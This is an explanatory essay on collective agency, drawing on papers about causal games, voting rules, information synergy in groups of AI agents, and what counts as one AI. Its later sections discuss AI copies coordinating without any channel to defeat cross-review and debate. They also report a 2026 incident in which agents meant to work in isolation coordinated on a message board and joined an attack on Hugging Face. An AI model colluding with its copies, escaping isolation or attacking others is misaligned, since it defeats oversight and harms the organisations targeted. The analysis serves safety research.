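The actor therefore chooses the hill. If the owner swaps the two probabilities, so that late deliveries usually earn the reward, the predictions become 0.69 for the canal and 0.48 for the hill, and the actor switches to the canal. A single agent that wanted the reward would do the same. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair chooses as such an agent would for all such probabilities, so the actor and critic together are a collective agent whose goal is the reward.

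This solves a puzzle about such systems. A standard method for reading incentives off a diagram implied that neither part had any reason to influence the state of the world (here, whether the robot is on time), yet the system as a whole clearly acts as if it had one. Earlier researchers had drawn the one-agent diagram as a possible alternative but gave no argument for it.

The actor and critic become one agent even though the critic gives the actor only one number for each action. But the proof covers changes to the world, the reward and the action, not changes to the critic. If someone froze the critic's predictions before the owner swapped the probabilities, the robot would keep going over the hill, while the one-agent model would wrongly predict that it would take the canal.

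### When a collective agent can't arise

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, their Proposition 16, that rules out collective agency in some cases. A group isn't a non-trivial agent in the simple model if three conditions hold:

1. Each member always follows the same rule, whatever changes elsewhere in the system.
2. The simple model keeps every detail of the information that the group's decision depends on.
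3. Every change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

The proof compares any two situations in the simple model. By the third condition, each corresponds to a situation in the detailed model, where the members follow the same rules in both. The group therefore responds to the same information in the same way in both situations, so it can't be a non-trivial agent, which would have to respond differently in at least two. For example, a network of thermostats, however large, won't reverse its rule when someone rewires the boiler.

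The second condition is needed because losing detail can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose an awning closes when it rains but not when it is windy, and a model records both as "bad weather". If the climate became rainier, the awning would be closed for a larger share of the time in bad weather, so it would seem to have adapted even though its rule had not changed.

In a safety method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who relies on each to expose the other's errors. The judge could no longer rely on them if they acted together as a collective agent with some other goal. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that their framework could help to rule this out. However, the theorem covers only members that never change their strategies, and good debaters would probably adapt to each other.

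### Five countries and three voting rules

To measure how closely a group resembles one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is the pollution from the citizen's own country and Q is the total from all five. The first two terms mean that some pollution at home brings benefits, but too much doesn't. The last is the harm from the world's pollution. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen.

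The simple model replaces the citizens with five agents, one per country, whose utility functions have the same form. The researchers then made polluting less attractive to individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to translate them into changes in each country's utility function, and tested it on 500 new interventions.

They tried three voting rules:

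- Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG), citizens report their utility functions, and a system of payments makes honesty their best policy. The country chooses the level with the highest total utility.
- Under median voting, the country chooses the level in the middle of what its citizens want.
- Under the random dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen of each country decides.

The baseline in this table is the error from simply guessing that the changes would have no effect:

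| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The one-agent model was bound to work well under VCG because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each citizen's own, so each country really is one agent. The small remaining error comes from the neural network. Median voting has no such guarantee, yet the one-agent model worked nearly as well there.

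Suppose three citizens want pollution levels of 2, 4 and 9, and a tax lowers each of these by 1. Under median voting, the country's level falls from 4 to 3, as it would if a single agent's wishes had changed slightly. Under a random dictator, the country also acts like a single agent each time, but that agent can change. Pollution might rise from 2 to 8 if the first citizen is in charge before the tax and the third after it.

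All three versions had the same kinds of citizens, with the same kinds of preferences and no way to talk to each other. Only the voting rule changed, and it determined whether a country behaved like one agent. This supports Korsgaard's view that having a way to settle conflicts matters more than how much people communicate. The comparison is imperfect, because a VCG ballot contains three numbers about each citizen, while the random dictator rule uses only one person's preferences. But median voting needs only one number from each citizen and did nearly as well as VCG.

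The percentages also don't show that the idea of agency was needed to make the predictions. Guessing that a tax will have no effect is a weak baseline. A neural network trained to predict pollution directly, without modelling countries as having goals, might have done just as well, but none was tested.

### Information that only the group has

Other measures don't require a proposed goal, only a record of what the members did. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide what two sources reveal about an outcome into three kinds of information:

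- Unique information is available from one source but not the other.
- Redundant information is available from either source.
- Synergistic information is available only from both sources together.

In the game where two members name the exclusive-or of their bits, the information about the answer is purely synergistic, because only the pair together has that one bit. If both members had seen the same bit and that bit were the answer, the information would be entirely redundant. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about the outcome that matters.

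Less extreme cases are harder to measure. With two sources, researchers can measure how much each reveals alone and how much both reveal together, but that gives three equations with four unknowns: the information unique to the first source, the information unique to the second, the redundant information and the synergistic information. They therefore have to add a definition, for example that the redundant information equals whatever the less informative source reveals. Several such definitions exist, and they can give different results. With six or more sources, the full calculation is too large to carry out.

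Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried this approach on groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent named a whole number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They do better if they respond differently from one another, because if the total is 10 too low and all ten agents add 5, it ends up 40 too high.

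One of Riedl's measures is

I(V now; V next) − the sum over all members of I(X now; V next),

where V is the group's error, X is one member's guess, and I is how many bits the first quantity reveals about the second. A positive result means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do, even when you add up what each guess reveals.

Riedl ran 600 groups, 200 with each of three sets of instructions. The typical result was positive for all three, but only about 3.5 percent of the groups gave a statistically significant result individually. That is no more than chance would produce, so the finding depends on combining many groups.

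The instructions changed how the agents worked together. Agents given only the rules of the game showed little coordination. When Riedl gave each agent a personality and background, the agents settled into more distinct habits, such as regularly guessing low. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, their habits began to complement each other. Yet the three kinds of group succeeded about equally often.

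Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better. Redundancy may reflect a common aim, and synergy may reflect different roles. As in the voting simulation, the agents exchanged no messages, so a change in communication can't explain the differences between conditions. However, Riedl used only one task and didn't test whether a group does better than one agent.

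Synergy and collective agency can also occur separately. Ten copies that always do the same thing provide only redundant information, so they show no emergence by Riedl and Rosas's criterion, although a one-agent model might predict them perfectly. Two coins carry synergistic information about whether they landed on the same side, but they have no goal. Riedl also warns that synergy appears in very simple systems and is not a sign of sophisticated thought.

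### The same kind of object at every level

A company is made of departments, departments are made of people, and some writers think people are made of smaller agents. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that researchers lack the mathematics to describe such systems, much as they lacked a theory of conflict and cooperation before game theory. He wants a theory that meets three demands:

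1. It represents a whole and its parts as the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" would fail, because a contract isn't an agent.
2. It can describe real situations, including conflict between levels and wholes that gain power at the expense of their parts.
3. Its objects have something like beliefs and goals.

Jørgensen and colleagues meet the first demand, since both citizens and countries are agents in causal games. But in their framework, each piece of the detailed model can belong to only one piece of the simple model, so a company and its individual employees can't both appear as agents in the simple model. This makes it hard to describe one of Kulveit's examples, a company that tries to make its staff more loyal.

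A group of agents isn't necessarily an agent itself. A reader who replied to Kulveit gave the example of two players who can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin. Both may have good reason to toss, for instance if each expects the other to predict and beat any definite choice. But an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a gamble to all of its possible results, so two coin tosses can't be the pair's single best plan, and their joint behaviour doesn't make sense as the pursuit of a goal.

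*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) offers another partial answer to Kulveit. It represents every agent as a list of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent gives high probabilities to the outcomes it favours, and its utility for each outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability. Combining several agents' lists gives another list, so the whole is the same type of object as its parts.

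Linear pooling and logarithmic pooling are two ways of combining the members' lists of probabilities. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, which is the same as picking a member at random and letting that member decide. Logarithmic pooling raises each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiplies them, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose Mia and Tom, with equal weights, are choosing dinner. Both strongly favour pizza, but Mia's second choice is sushi and Tom's is curry:

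| | Pizza | Sushi | Curry | Mia's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia alone | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 |
| Tom alone | 90% | 2% | 8% | |
| Linear pooling | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |

Tom's results mirror Mia's, so both do worse under linear pooling than they would alone and better under logarithmic pooling, which favours the option they agree on. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone in some groups, but not in all, if there are at least three possible outcomes. With only two outcomes and two members who disagree, one member's gain is always the other's loss.

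The random dictator therefore does badly in this theory too, though for a different reason than in the voting simulation. The theory's weak point is that it equates what an agent expects with what it wants. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption for language models, whose training rewards them for giving high probabilities to the text that comes next. The assumption is less natural for people, since someone can be sure that it will rain and still hope for sun.

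### Hidden conflicts and missed abilities

Treating many agents as one can hide conflict. A model that treats a country as one agent may predict its pollution almost perfectly, but it doesn't show which citizens the country's policy harms or who might try to overturn it.

Treating a group only as separate agents can miss abilities and goals that no member has. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes group abilities from group goals. A termite colony has the ability to build a mound, which no single termite can do. The goal of building a mound also helps predict the colony's behaviour, although it may not help predict what any one termite does.

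The AI examples from Hammond and colleagues are more speculative. A program that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that makes chemicals might together be able to develop dangerous compounds. The moderation programs on a social network might together steer users' political views, even though each one only raises engagement or filters out unwanted posts. Tests of each program alone could miss these risks, so Hammond and colleagues call for tests of whole groups.

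In February 2025, some researchers knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. A possible case appeared in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation began to coordinate through a shared message board, and some 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the group reached milestones its members probably couldn't have reached alone, though coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

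*The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) describes a group of agents as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". Conventions and projects outlasted the agents that started them, and some agents took risks with their own tasks to gain information for the others. But the group had no unified way of making decisions. One agent promised to take part in a risky experiment and then tried to delay it, and another reminded it of its promise. A model of the group as a single agent might predict the experiment, but it would leave out the first agent's hesitation and the second's pressure on it.

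The logs are not enough to show whether the group would pass the causal test, because they record only what the agents did, and the test also depends on what the agents would have done in other circumstances.

### What counts as one AI?

So far the members have been easy to count, but with AI systems even that can be unclear. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 aspen trees in Utah. The trees are genetically identical and grow from one root system. You can cut down one tree without harming the rest, so in that sense each is an individual, but the whole grove is also one organism. Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, argues that AI systems are similarly hard to count. When someone says that an AI is protecting its goals, "an AI" could refer to any of these:

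- a conversation, with its own history and purpose
- a model, meaning one set of weights that may be running thousands of conversations
- a character, meaning a stable personality such as the one people know as Claude

A model is distinct from the characters it plays. One model can play several, and engineers could probably recreate a character quite faithfully by training a different model on enough examples of its behaviour. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six possible units, including a model's whole line of versions, a collective, and a model together with the software around it. It also describes a view on which replacing the model partway through a conversation ends one candidate mind and starts another, even if the user notices nothing.

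Whether to treat a system as one agent or several matters when one AI system is supposed to check another. Suppose a company has one copy of a model write software and a second copy review it. The company has an independent reviewer if each conversation is a separate agent, but if the model is the agent, it is reviewing its own work. Kulveit compares this to fencing with a toothpick in each hand, where it is hard to have a real fight because whatever controls each hand knows too much about the other.

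Cutting off messages between the copies might not make them independent. Each could predict the other by considering what it would do itself, and they could use those predictions to coordinate without any communication channel. Kulveit gives this as an argument, without experimental results.

He advises researchers to check whether a conclusion about safety survives under different ideas of what the individual is. In practice, each choice would call for different tests and different remedies:

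| Unit | What to test | What to correct after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | How one conversation develops, including over a long time | The instructions and history of that conversation |
| Model | Many conversations at once, including copies that could help each other | The weights, which affects every copy |
| Character | The same character on different models | The training that produces it, in every model that has it |
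| Group | The members working together with their usual tools | The members' roles, links and rules for deciding |

The unit an AI system identifies with may also affect what it does. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper that Kulveit co-wrote, argues that an AI system can coherently identify with a conversation, a model or a character. According to an online *Literature Review*, the paper's experiments found that changing what a model identified with altered its tendency to take harmful actions as much as changing its goals did. If so, a model that passes a safety test while it identifies with one conversation may need testing again when it identifies with all its copies.

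Responsibility is harder to assign. One reader of *The Pando Problem* suggested worrying less about which AI to blame and more about how to design the whole system. The people who build and run the system would still be answerable for its design. Grinbaum argues that a group such as the one on the message board can have authority over its members even though people can't hold it responsible, because its membership keeps changing and no institution answers for it.

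Observers tend to look for a leader. The best-known coordinator on the message board assigned a lot of work, but it wasn't the main coordinator of the attack, and it often asked other agents to delegate in turn. Shutting it down might not have stopped the group, because when other coordinators disappeared during those days, agents that were still running took over their projects.
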